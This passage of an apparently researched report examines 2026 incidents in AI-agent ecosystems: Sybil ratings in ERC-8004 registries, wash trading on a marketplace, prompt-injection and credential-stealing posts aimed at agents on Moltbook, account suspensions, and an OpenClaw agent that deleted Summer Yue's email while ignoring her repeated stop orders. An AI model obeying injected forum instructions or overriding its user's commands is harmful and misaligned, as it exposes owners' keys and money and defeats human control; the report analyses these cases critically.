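The researchers compared the cost of a rating with what an attacker might gain. Among agents on Base with traceable x402 payments, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the fee for one record. Fake ratings were therefore cheap, but for most of these agents they offered little gain, because $0.70 was the median agent's entire visible income and an attacker who raised a rival's score would not automatically capture any of it.

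### Who wrote the ratings

The study covers every registration and rating on the three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid registration file and a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
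| Share of records from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Few of the registered agents offered anything to review. The researchers describe the 3%, 4% and 15% as agents with a live service, but they counted any service listed in a registration file, whether or not it worked. More than half of the Ethereum entries had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain most entries had a file, but owners had copied the contents. One description of a trading agent appeared in about 49,000 registrations, nearly all on that blockchain.

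A new wallet usually can't submit a rating until someone sends it currency to pay the fees, so the researchers looked for Sybil reviewers by tracing each reviewer's first sender, then that sender's own first sender, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose trails led back to the same account, including when that account had funded one reviewer on Base and another on Ethereum.

As with Ling and colleagues' x402 wallets, a shared funder doesn't prove a shared owner. The researchers excluded funders that were programs on the blockchain, but their published rule doesn't exempt platforms that fund their customers' wallets, or crypto exchanges, which may pay many customers' withdrawals from one account. Platforms do handle registrations in bulk; for example, an account linked to Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities on Base and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses. The researchers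 call the groups "candidate" campaigns.

On Base, 770 records came with a proof of payment, and flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of them, the same share as among records without any evidence. The researchers traced 669 of the proofs to x402 payments, nearly all of which went into the shared escrow account of a single marketplace. These flagged reviewers may have been real customers whose wallets the marketplace had funded, or sellers who bought from themselves. The funding trail is consistent with both.

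The method can also miss fraud. In the study's clearest case on Base, one account used a program to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The flagging rule doesn't count programs as funders, so the researchers had to trace this group separately by finding out who had triggered the program. The flagged shares could therefore overstate or understate the amount of manipulation.

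The wallets' behavior is better evidence of fabrication than their shared funder. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with one funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. They gave a score of 70 in 73% of cases, and on their busiest day they submitted a record every 14 seconds on average. These were plainly not 20 customers rating services they had used. The blockchain had only 76 reviewers, so this group alone was enough to make its ratings worthless, whatever the exact share of Sybils.

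RNWY's *What Is an ERC-8004 Sybil Attack?* also finds signs of fabricated ratings on Base, using a different method that examines the history of reviewers' wallets. In February 2026 it listed an agent with 1,511 ratings averaging 100, all from wallets with no earlier transactions. RNWY runs a site that scores agents, so it benefits from distrust of the raw ratings, but anyone can check a wallet's history on the ledger.

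Payment histories are weaker evidence. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the type of payment that x402 uses, but the others could have paid another way or tried a free service. The histories do show that almost none of the feedback can have come from x402 customers.

The estimates of how many agents would lose all their feedback also vary slightly, with another tally in the same study giving 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4% instead of the figures in the table. In both tallies, most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base had no rating from outside the flagged groups, while most on Ethereum had at least one.

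### Selective on Ethereum, indiscriminate on Base

Flagged reviewers on Ethereum concentrated on agents that someone might hire. Among rated agents with a valid file and a service, 81% had feedback from flagged reviewers, compared with 9% of those with no link to a file. For agents with a service that also had other reviews, removing the flagged ones lowered the score by a median of 15.9 points. One group of nine wallets submitted 90 records about three agents, and 80 of those records were scores of 100. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* concludes that attackers on Ethereum deliberately inflated the ratings of the most valuable agents.

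That is probably right about some of them, but honest reviewers would also concentrate on agents with services, because nobody can use the others. The gap of 15.9 points is better evidence of inflation, though the study's own findings about scales make its size hard to trust. Reviewers used the score field for very different things. On Ethereum, 268 records are tagged "reachable", and most use a score of 1 to mean yes. An agent with one such record and one rating of 100 has an average of 50.5, although both reviewers approved of it. If many of the unflagged records were of this kind, removing the scores of 100 would lower the averages even if every reviewer had been honest.

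On Base, flagged reviewers had reviewed 94% of rated agents with a service and 98.5% of those with no link to a file. There were 11,800 agents without a link, about two-fifths of all rated agents on Base, and a buyer who found one in the registry would have had no address for hiring it. The flagged ratings did not generally raise scores either. For agents with a service and some other feedback, removing the flagged ratings left the median score unchanged. BNB Smart Chain fell between the two, with heavy contamination everywhere and slightly more among agents with services.

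Fees may explain part of this contrast. A rating on Ethereum cost about 20 times as much as one on Base, so raters there had more reason to choose targets carefully. The purpose of the ratings on Base is harder to guess. The researchers describe them as automated seeding, in which a program goes through a long list of agents and gives each a similar score. Many records have tags such as "trustscore" and "contractrisk", which suggests that some came from services that automatically grade every new registration. Such a service could use many wallets without meaning to deceive anyone, but its ratings would still mislead a buyer who took each wallet for a separate customer.

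The volume of feedback continued to grow. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records on 26 networks on 3 August 2026. Base had 79% of the records, or about ten for each registered agent. The totals came from a registry's public interface, and some are lower than the May study's, so the two sets of counts don't give a growth rate. Jin and colleagues think the high number on Base shows that people there actively use the reputation system, but given the findings from May, it could just as well reflect more seeding.

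### The seller that bought from itself

Rankings based on purchases instead of opinions can also be manipulated, because a seller can fake purchases through wash trading. Ramji and colleagues calculated what an attacker would have to spend to manipulate several rankings of x402 sellers. One ranking adds up what each seller has received from customers who have bought from the same sellers as the buyer. An attacker can reach first place for about two cents by having a fake customer make a tiny purchase from a seller the buyer already uses, then sending a large payment from that customer to itself. In a ranking by usage, overtaking the leading seller would take $217,539 in fees, but a place in the top 25 costs only $310.

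The best-described real case comes from Agoragentic, a marketplace where agents buy services from one another. According to Agoragentic's own report, the marketplace opened on 28 February 2026, and a seller called Revenue Cell 27b3 registered two days later. The seller published 15 services at the minimum price of $0.01 per call, and these returned valid responses.

Thirty buyer accounts then appeared in six waves and bought only from Revenue Cell. The company counted 6,039 purchases in under four hours, out of 6,281 in the market's history. The marketplace's formula awarded "Audited" status to sellers with 100 successful calls, regardless of who the buyers were, so Revenue Cell qualified.

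The company's figure of one cent per call overstates the cost. The seller received 95% of each payment, so a person who owned both accounts lost only the marketplace's 5% cut. At that rate, the 100 calls needed for "Audited" status cost five cents, and the whole campaign cost about $3. If the buyers paid with promotional credits from the marketplace, the owner may have made money, since the seller received about $57. The report mentions such credits but does not say whether the buyers used them.

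A routine audit of the database exposed the scheme. One seller accounted for 96% of all purchases, and its customers bought from nobody else. Eight of these customers' accounts, named BuyerX1 to BuyerX8, were created within 34 seconds, and four more, named BuyerBot-1 to BuyerBot-4, within two seconds. The company had already written software to detect such clusters but had never scheduled it to run. Its traffic limits slowed the buyers but did not stop them.

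The company banned Revenue Cell, removed its 15 listings and suspended all 30 buyers. It also set the accounts' balances and promotional credits to zero and kept the $5 the seller had deposited as a bond. According to the report, no other user's balance changed.

The only source for this account is Agoragentic's own report, which the company wrote partly to advertise the safeguards it had added. Agoragentic publishes no records that outsiders could use to check the account. The purchases were entries in the company's own database, so they would not necessarily appear on the public blockchain.

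The report also contradicts itself. The purchases listed for the six waves add up to 6,052, not the stated 6,039. It says that the buyers' accounts appeared within seconds of one another, but the nine accounts that made most of the purchases appeared over a period of 106 minutes. The figure of under four hours matches the time between the first and last waves of new accounts, but another passage dates the operation to 2–5 March. Careless writing would explain these discrepancies. The main claim is still believable because it embarrassed the company, which had to admit that the sales figure on its homepage was 26 times too high.

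### Scripts or language models

Nothing in Agoragentic's report indicates that a language model decided to cheat. The numbered accounts appeared seconds apart, as they would if a short program had created them in a loop. An agent told to raise revenue could have devised the scheme and written that program, but only the seller's logs would show this. The report describes the decisions of only one language model, which the marketplace used to review listings. It approved all 15 of Revenue Cell's listings, which was reasonable because the fraud was in the later purchases.

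The same applies to the 80 wallets on Base. Of these, 56 followed an identical sequence: eight transactions, ten ratings and then no further activity. Their behavior would probably have varied more if a model had chosen each step.

The text of the reviews is more ambiguous. RNWY thinks much of it is AI-generated, citing generic praise that never mentions an actual use of the agent. Some of it looks templated. A review of an Ethereum agent in Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) gives a score of 100 for "privacy" and comments, "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments." The comment is about the standard and doesn't mention the agent. Quicknode shows the same sentence, also with a score of 100, in a review of a different agent on Base a day earlier. Another review of that Base agent, also on Quicknode, has a full stop in the middle of a sentence, as if a program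 had pasted in a ready-made phrase. A language model may have originally written the phrases, but a simple script could have combined and posted them.

Registered agents do not seem to have rated one another much either. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a forum post by OB-David, mapped feedback on Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and found that most of it came from ordinary accounts and that ratings between agents were rare. OB-David asks readers to point out flaws in the method, and agents could have submitted ratings from unregistered wallets. Still, neither the post nor the larger study offers evidence that agents colluded on their own initiative to praise each other.

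The fabricated ratings are not interaction failures under the replacement test, regardless of who controlled the wallets. Whoever planned these campaigns had decided in advance which agents to rate or which services to buy, so fixed scripts in place of the reviewers and buyers would have produced the same records. If an agent trusted the ratings and bought something useless, that would be a single-agent failure, as in the bakery case where the seller had rigged the ranking alone.

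There is no record of a buyer choosing a seller because of a fabricated rating. The ERC-8004 study left financial losses to future work and did not establish which buyers, if any, consulted the scores before paying. According to Agoragentic, all of Revenue Cell's customers were its own puppets, so its false reputation won it no outside sales. The only party known to have relied on the inflated numbers was the marketplace, which used them on its homepage and in its internal assessments. Honest sellers may have lost business to competitors with fake ratings, but showing this would require a log of a buyer reading an inflated score and then choosing a seller.

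## Moltbook: scams, votes and the question of who was acting

Moltbook is a forum for agents that opened in late January 2026. Participating agents regularly read messages from strangers, and thousands of these messages contain requests to run commands, reveal access keys or cast votes. Researchers have collected millions of posts. The attempted scams are well documented, but it is less clear whether any worked or how many of the posts came from agents.

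### How an agent takes part

Moltbook was designed for agents that run on OpenClaw, the software behind Lobstar Wilde. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent joins. The owner installs a file of instructions from Moltbook, the agent registers with a single request to the site's server, and a person confirms the account by email and with a post on X. The agent then regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, reading the feed and sometimes commenting or posting. Agents did this about every four hours at first, and every 30 minutes from 5 February.

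Agents can vote posts and comments up or down, and each agent has a cumulative reputation score called karma. In February, Moltbook also began to set puzzles for agents trying to post. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces the instructions its researchers gave their own agents. An agent has five minutes to solve a sum hidden in garbled text, and is suspended after ten failures. A person or a script that passes the puzzle to a language model could also solve it.

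The number of registered agents is a poor measure of how many took part. Moltbook claimed more than 2.8 million agents on the homepage shown in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), but Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 120,811 accounts had posted by 9 March.

Meta announced on 10 March that it had bought Moltbook. According to Republic World's *Meta Acquires AI Agent Social Network Moltbook* (2026), the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, were to join Meta's AI research division. The forum seems to have kept running afterwards, because *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), revised in October, covers more than 4 million posts, about three times as many as Zerhoudi and colleagues had collected by 9 March.

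Moltbook's staff had a large influence over what agents did through the shared checklist. Around 1 March, a new version added an instruction not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. Zerhoudi and colleagues had no control group and only a few days of data after the change, but a sudden drop of that size is hard to explain otherwise. The drop therefore came from a shared instruction and is not evidence that agents influenced one another.

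### One message under 136 names

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei et al., 2026) covers 137,485 posts by 27,269 agents from Moltbook's first nine days. One message, a short command to "mint" (create new units of) a token called CLAW, appeared 2,411 times under 136 agent names. Minting commands later became far more common, and by 9 March they made up 64.1% of the posts in Moltbook's largest community, or roughly 533,000 posts.

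Zhang and colleagues describe the 2,411 posts as a single coordinated operation. The identical wording is weak evidence of this, because the command has a fixed format and unconnected people who wanted the token would have posted the same text. The researchers also looked for accounts with a common owner more generally, using four signals:

- identical posts or comments under different names
- activity in the same ten-minute periods
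- names that differ only by a number
- replies by an agent to its own posts

At least one of the four signals appeared in 3,734 agents, or 13.7% of the total. Numbered names are the most convincing signal, and the largest family had 141 members, all called "coalition_node_" followed by a number. Shared active periods are weaker evidence, because agents with the same checklist may wake at the same times. Replying to oneself, which 1,183 agents did, doesn't suggest a second account at all. Only 20 agents showed three or more signals. The 13.7% figure therefore better describes how many accounts are worth investigating than how many had a common owner. The method would also miss an owner who varied the names and wording.

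Zerhoudi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that Moltbook had no bot farms. They found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, 99.99% of them to only one agent. But 71.1% of the X accounts had a default picture and no biography, and the median account had no followers. One person could have run many agents by opening an empty X account for each, much as the raters in the agent registries used many wallets. Neither study can show how many people owned the agents.

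### Posts that tried to take over agents

The most careful count of malicious posts comes from *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), which covers 228,684 posts by about 39,500 accounts from 28 January to 13 February. A language model first separated harmful posts from benign ones, then classified the harmful ones as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Experts checked a sample of about 400 posts across all categories, and a cybersecurity specialist reviewed the posts the model had flagged as malicious. The final count was 3,378 malicious posts, or 1.48% of the total.

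Some of these posts were meant to control votes. One, titled "URGENT: Execute these 3 upvotes right now", contained a command that would cast votes with the reader's Moltbook key. Others targeted the owner's computer or accounts. A guide to becoming a "MoltGov citizen" told agents to install a program that, according to 10a Labs, copied their access keys and added the computer to a botnet, a network of machines under an attacker's control. Another post offered free use of a Claude model through an outside server, whose operator could have read everything the agent sent. OpenClaw agents can run commands and install software, so an agent that treated such a post as an instruction could have carried it out.

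A few accounts wrote many of the 3,378 posts that the study classed as malicious. The largest group, a trading-signal scam, had about 207 posts (6.13%) from two accounts. The second-largest, about 181 false predictions of the collapse of civilisation, also came from two accounts. Those predictions hardly fit the study's definition of malicious content, which is technical exploitation or scams, so the total probably includes some posts that posed no threat to an agent. The third-largest group, links to cryptocurrency scams, had about 112 posts from 112 accounts, which could belong to many separate scammers or to one who used each account once.

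Posting was even more concentrated in two floods on 31 January, both from the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman. The first had 5,295 posts offering "Karma for Karma", 4,999 of them in a single minute. The second had 1,884 posts that greeted other agents cheerfully and used prompt injection to seek votes and followers, with fake commands written to imitate hidden system instructions. 10a Labs thinks one operator probably controlled both accounts with a program, and the speed and repeated text make this very likely.

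10a Labs did not measure whether any agent complied. Zhang and colleagues used keywords to find attacks and sort the replies. They classed 4.9% of the replies as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, and in another 17% the agents discussed the attack as a philosophical question. A compliant reply doesn't prove that the agent carried out the instruction, and the keyword method makes obvious mistakes. One of the researchers' examples of prompt injection is a post that openly describes a flaw in Moltbook's voting system.

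### Votes that nobody may have cast

That post, "The Scoreboard is Fake", included a program that sent 50 votes at once. Such an attack lets one account vote many times if the server checks the later votes for duplicates before it has recorded the first one.

Some of Moltbook's scores are hard to explain without manipulation of this kind. The four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data had a combined score of about 2.77 million points, though the dataset contained only 27,269 agents. All four urged agents to free themselves from human control or used similar rhetoric. The researchers report that attack posts scored six times as much as other posts on average, and conclude that the platform rewarded them. But a few posts with implausible scores can greatly raise an average, so this doesn't show that agents generally preferred attacks.

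Three of the four posts came from SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) independently identified these three accounts and a fourth, WinWard, as a probable bot farm. The four wrote 32.4% of the comments Li collected from the forum's first days, and posted nearly all of theirs on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Whoever ran these accounts may also have inflated their scores, though neither study establishes this.

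The scores do not appear in Zerhoudi and colleagues' later dataset, which runs to 9 March and contains no post with more than 7,858 upvotes. Moltbook may have corrected the scores or removed the posts, or the two datasets may have recorded scores differently.

Karma is no more dependable. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between an agent's karma and its number of followers, and interpreted this as confirming that karma indicates trust. Zerhoudi and colleagues put the same correlation at 0.001. In their data, the agent with the most karma (about 235,000) had written four posts, so a buyer who chose an agent by its karma would have learned very little about its work.

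### The database that anyone could edit

For the first few days, outsiders could have changed any of this directly. Wiz, a cloud security company, reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that it found a database key in the code Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is harmless if the database limits what its holder can see, but Moltbook had not set up those limits. Anyone with the key could read the access tokens of 1.5 million agents and then post as any of them. They could also edit existing posts, which Wiz demonstrated by rewriting one.

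Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last gap at 01:00 the next morning. Wiz names no one who misused the access, but the name on any post from before then, including those in the two floods of 31 January, is weak evidence of who wrote it.

The database also showed that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each. Wiz concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". That fairly describes the registrations, since a simple program could create agents without limit, but it describes the posts much less well because most registered agents never posted. A few people could have registered hundreds of thousands of idle agents while everyone else ran one.

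Wiz also found that a person could publish a post under an agent's name by sending an ordinary web request, and that Moltbook had no way to check whether a language model had written the post.

### Judging autonomy by the clock

Li tried to identify human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its checklist should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who tells an agent to post will do so whenever it suits them. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an author's posts divided by the average gap. An author with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours has a coefficient of about 0.2. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but a coefficient above 1.

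Li classed authors with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1 as human-influenced. Among the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The other 82% of authors had posted too rarely to classify.

The thresholds are doubtful because an agent doesn't post every time it checks the forum. If it posts at each check with probability *p*, regardless of what it did before, the coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half its checks has a coefficient of 0.71, which is too high for it to count as autonomous even though no person has intervened.

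Interruptions can cause a fully automatic agent to be classified as human-influenced. Li reports that Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours at the start of February. An agent that posts every four hours, with ten normal gaps and one of 48 hours because of the shutdown, would have a coefficient of variation of about 1.6. Li removed gaps shorter than a second but describes no correction for the shutdown. The switch from four-hour to 30-minute checks on 5 February would also have made automatic agents look erratic. When Li used three-day windows, which reduce these problems, the autonomous share ranged from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% just after it. The overall share of 15.3% therefore depends heavily on the period chosen.

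Li's main evidence for the method comes from the hours after the site came back. Moltbook had reset every agent's access token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. Because every agent needed its owner's help to return, an early return shows only that the owner was paying attention. But elsewhere Li writes that the agents with regular timing came back first. Li also gives two dates for the start of the shutdown, 31 January and 1 February. The earlier date cannot be right, because 10a Labs recorded a burst of posts more than three hours after the site would have gone offline.

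Regular timing does not prove that a language model was acting either. A simple script on a timer also posts very regularly, and one group of CLAW minting posts came out as 64% autonomous. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their study, but they took it as a sign of automation because the agents acted in rapid bursts. The busiest agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than a person can type, though a person may have started the program.

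Zhang and colleagues looked instead at when the agents were active. Activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which they read as indirect evidence that people ran most of the agents interactively. The daily cycle does reflect the owners' habits, but automatic agents could produce it too, because OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine and stops when the owner shuts the computer down for the night.

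Li also looked for the first posts on six themes that made headlines, including machine consciousness, a lobster religion and cryptocurrency promotion. None came from an author with clearly regular timing. But only four of the six first authors could be classified. Since 84.7% of classifiable authors were not regular, four picked at random would include no regular ones about half the time. People probably did start some of these themes, but the timing is only weak evidence of that.

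The evidence of human direction is much stronger for particular campaigns than for the forum as a whole. People almost certainly directed the floods of 31 January and the four accounts that commented in sync. The available data do not show whether an ordinary post came from a model acting on its checklist, a model following its owner's request, or a script with no model at all.

### Attempts without a traced loss

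None of these studies identifies an agent that lost money or credentials because it obeyed a Moltbook post, and neither does Wiz.

The evidence on credentials comes closest. Zhang and colleagues found 572 pieces of text that looked like access keys in content from 101 agents, but such text may be an example or made up. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested the keys they found for services such as Amazon's cloud and the payment company Stripe, and none worked. Some were several days old, so their owners could have cancelled them. Wiz found OpenAI keys in agents' private messages, which anyone could read through the open database. Wiz doesn't report that anyone tricked the agents into sharing the keys, or that anyone used them.

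There is even less evidence of stolen money. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 different Ethereum addresses on Moltbook, of which 3,529 had been used in transactions. In a random sample of the cryptocurrency addresses, several of the transactions had taken place well before the posts appeared, so the posts could not have caused them. They left the question of real-world transactions to future work.

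Losses may still have occurred. If an agent had installed the MoltGov program, the theft would have happened on its owner's computer, where researchers who download public posts could not see it. To trace it, they would need the owner's log and evidence that someone had used the stolen key or emptied the wallet.

Under the replacement test, a loss of this kind would usually be a single-agent failure, since a fixed script could have posted the same trap. Interaction would matter if the agent saw the post only because other agents had voted for it or commented on it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts with more comments also tended to have more upvotes (a correlation of 0.317), and suggest that visibility and votes reinforce each other. If one operator supplied the votes and comments, as may have happened with Moltbook's highest-scoring posts, the post could have reached the agent without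 any response from other agents.

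## Accounts locked because of what agents did

In February 2026, many people who ran OpenClaw agents lost access to an account when Google suspended them over the agents' traffic. A platform may also suspend an owner because an automated safeguard has made a mistake, and an agent could lock out its own owner, for instance by changing a password. Theft is another way to lose an account, but nobody has traced a stolen account to a Moltbook post. The evidence on lockouts is thin. It consists mostly of users' complaints, short company statements and press reports based on them, without the platforms' logs or a count of the accounts affected.

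### What the OpenClaw agents sent to Google

Antigravity is Google's platform for writing software with AI agents. Subscribers to Google's AI plans, which cost up to about $250 a month, can use Gemini models through it. When a subscriber logs in, Google issues an OAuth token, which lets software use the account without the password. According to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules*, OpenClaw users had a plugin that worked with this login. The plugin let the agent send its prompts to servers that Google intended only for its own products, more cheaply than through the official channels.

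These were ordinary requests to a language model, but there were too many of them. Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, called them "malicious usage" in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage, cutting off OpenClaw users*, but his complaint was that a massive increase in traffic had degraded service for other customers and that Google had limited capacity. He also acknowledged that some users had not known they were breaking the rules.

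Agents can put a heavy load on a service with a flat monthly price because they can keep sending requests all night, while people stop to read and sleep. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a minute and its human users send 900. One agent sending 20 a minute makes no noticeable difference, but ten bring the total to 1,100, and requests start to slow down or fail for everyone. Anthropic had this problem before Google did. VentureBeat reports that the company restricted use of its coding agent, Claude Code, in 2025 after saying that some customers ran it around the clock.

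Under the replacement test, the slowdown was not an interaction failure, because ten fixed scripts sending the same requests at the same times would have overloaded the service just as badly. The overload was an effect of numbers. It was closest to a common-cause failure, since many owners had connected their agents the same way, although they shared a login method rather than a mistaken model or data feed. Agents could have worsened the slowdown by reacting to it, for example by resending failed requests, but Mohan did not report this.

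The suspension of a particular owner is a separate failure. Mohan said that Google blocked accounts where most of the activity came from outside Antigravity, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the outside share was over 90% in many cases. An account can have a high outside share without adding much load. One user in a Google support forum said that Google suspended his account after he called Gemini twice through another tool. If he made no other requests, his outside share was 100%, though he added almost nothing to the overload. An owner could therefore break the rule with a single agent, but Google might not have enforced it so abruptly if there had been only a few such agents.

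### What owners lost and what Google restored

Complaints began to fill Google's support forums around 12–14 February, according to an earlier report by PiunikaWeb (2026). In a typical complaint, *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, Khoshbahar says Google restricted his $249-a-month account without notice after he connected Gemini to OpenClaw. Others in the thread said that Google's two support departments had each referred them to the other, and that Google was still charging them.

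The most specific account of what Google suspended is a reply from its support staff, which another user quoted in the same thread. The staff wrote that the user could no longer use Antigravity, Gemini CLI (a tool for using Gemini from the command line) or any other service that relied on the same private interface. They said this was because he had used his Antigravity credentials in OpenClaw, and that Google had a "zero tolerance policy" and could not reverse the decision.

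It is less clear whether anyone lost a whole Google account. PiunikaWeb first reported that users had lost everything, including YouTube, but Mohan and Google DeepMind said that the company had cut off only Antigravity. One user then posted a notice saying that Google had disabled his entire account for a policy violation, though the notice did not mention OpenClaw. Digital Watch also mentions subscribers who reported temporary problems with Gmail. Both sides could be right, because some of the people who complained had connected OpenClaw to their Gmail, according to VentureBeat, and that might have triggered a different safeguard. PiunikaWeb presents the loss of Gemini CLI as contradicting Mohan, but the support reply says that Gemini CLI used the same interface as Antigravity, so the Antigravity cutoff would explain that loss.

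VentureBeat also suggests a commercial motive, because OpenAI had announced on 15 February that it was hiring OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger. But the complaints had started before the announcement, and Google later named two other tools, Claude Code and OpenCode, in the same prohibition. Overload is the simpler explanation, though rivalry may have made Google less patient.

On 27 February Google reversed the suspensions, despite its "zero tolerance" reply. PiunikaWeb reports that the company let back in everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools, whereas Mohan had earlier promised to help only users who had not known the rules. In the forum thread *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, a Google representative described an automated process to restore all affected accounts, and at least one user confirmed that it had worked. The prohibition remained,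 and Google told people who wanted to use other tools to get an API key, the official credential for outside software.

Suspensions continued after that. In *Request for Account Review*, a user says that he lost access in mid-April after testing OpenCode with his Gemini login and that he did not know this was forbidden.

One of the later cases is the clearest example of an agent's software causing the lockout. A user in the restoration thread had set OpenClaw to use the Chinese model Kimi, but OpenClaw switched to an Antigravity connection left over from an old test, and Google then banned him. He had not asked for the switch, whereas most of the other owners had chosen the forbidden connection themselves. If his report is accurate, this was a single-agent failure in the operating layer. A simple program with the same fallback setting would have done the same, and deleting the old login would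 have prevented the switch.

### Suspensions by mistake

Google may also have suspended people who had not connected an outside agent. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, vrbarros says he had used Antigravity for only a few hours, without OpenClaw or any bots. He had added only a browser extension that showed his remaining quota, and he suspected it had triggered the suspension. Another user reported a ban after installing a different Antigravity extension. These reports suggest that Google's detection also flagged harmless tools, but neither user could see why Google had flagged them.

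In a better-known case, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at once in April 2026, all belonging to Belo, a financial technology company in Argentina. "We simply got an email, and that was it, goodbye Claude," its chief technology officer, Pato Molina, said in Business Today's *"Never put all your eggs in one basket," fintech CTO warns* (2026). According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Anthropic cited a policy violation but did not say which rule Belo had broken. The company could appeal only through an online form.

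Belo got its accounts back after 15 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that the only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably from an automated system. According to the article, it was unclear whether Anthropic had found the error itself or had responded to public criticism of how it treated Molina.

The OECD monitor entry *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* goes further than the reports support. Its AI-generated summary states as fact that automated safeguards suspended the accounts, and its title attributes the decision to Claude. A false positive could have come from a simple rule or a separate classifier, and nothing in the reports indicates that a Claude model made the decision. The reports also don't mention anything an agent at Belo did to provoke the suspensions, so the replacement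 test can't be applied. The Belo case is evidence that a business can lose its agents overnight because of someone else's mistake, but not that agents caused the lockout.

Belo may not have been the only such company. An anonymous Hacker News user, alpinisme, says in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* that about 70 people at an agricultural technology company woke up to suspension emails on the same Monday. Each email invited its recipient to appeal individually, so alpinisme looked for a cause in his own recent activity until colleagues reported the same message. A day later, the company was still waiting for an answer. The post does not name the company or give the reason for the suspension, so it is unclear from the post whether Anthropic made a mistake.

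In both cases the accounts were locked together because they belonged to one organisation. A single decision about the organisation could have locked out every employee without dozens of separate errors or any reaction between their agents. A second Claude account would have been a poor backup for the same reason.

### Stories of agents that shut out their owners

Stories from early 2026 of agents deliberately locking their owners out of their accounts remain unconfirmed. No primary record, such as an agent's log or a notice from the company that hosted the account, has surfaced for any of them. A Moltbook post would not be enough to confirm one, since people could post there under an agent's name.

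An agent that controls its owner's inbox and browser could lock the owner out of an account. Many websites let users reset a password through an emailed link, so the agent could request the link, open it and choose a new password. To confirm a case, investigators would need the website's record of the password change and a log connecting it to the agent. They would also need to rule out an intruder who had taken over the agent or the account.

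In the best-documented loss of control from this period, an OpenClaw agent acted on its user's email without her approval, though no account was locked. Willison (2026) reproduces messages between the agent and its user, the AI researcher Summer Yue. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw summarised the conversation, and the summary left out her instruction. The agent started clearing out old messages and carried on after she wrote, within three minutes, "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW".

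Yue's agent ignored her orders but did not lock her out of the account. Her case is more like Lobstar Wilde's than the lockout stories, because both agents acted after losing information from an earlier conversation. Yue's case also involved only one agent. Another agent disabled its own email, but that is also different from locking out an owner.

### Amazon's attempts to keep out shopping agents

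An agent can also lose access when a website objects to it, even if the customer has given it permission. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to block the shopping assistant in its Comet browser. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a person and for refusing to stop.

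In March 2026 a federal judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a temporary injunction against Perplexity over its Comet browser. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding of strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there. Chesney delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put it on hold on 17 March, the day it was due to start, so it never took effect.

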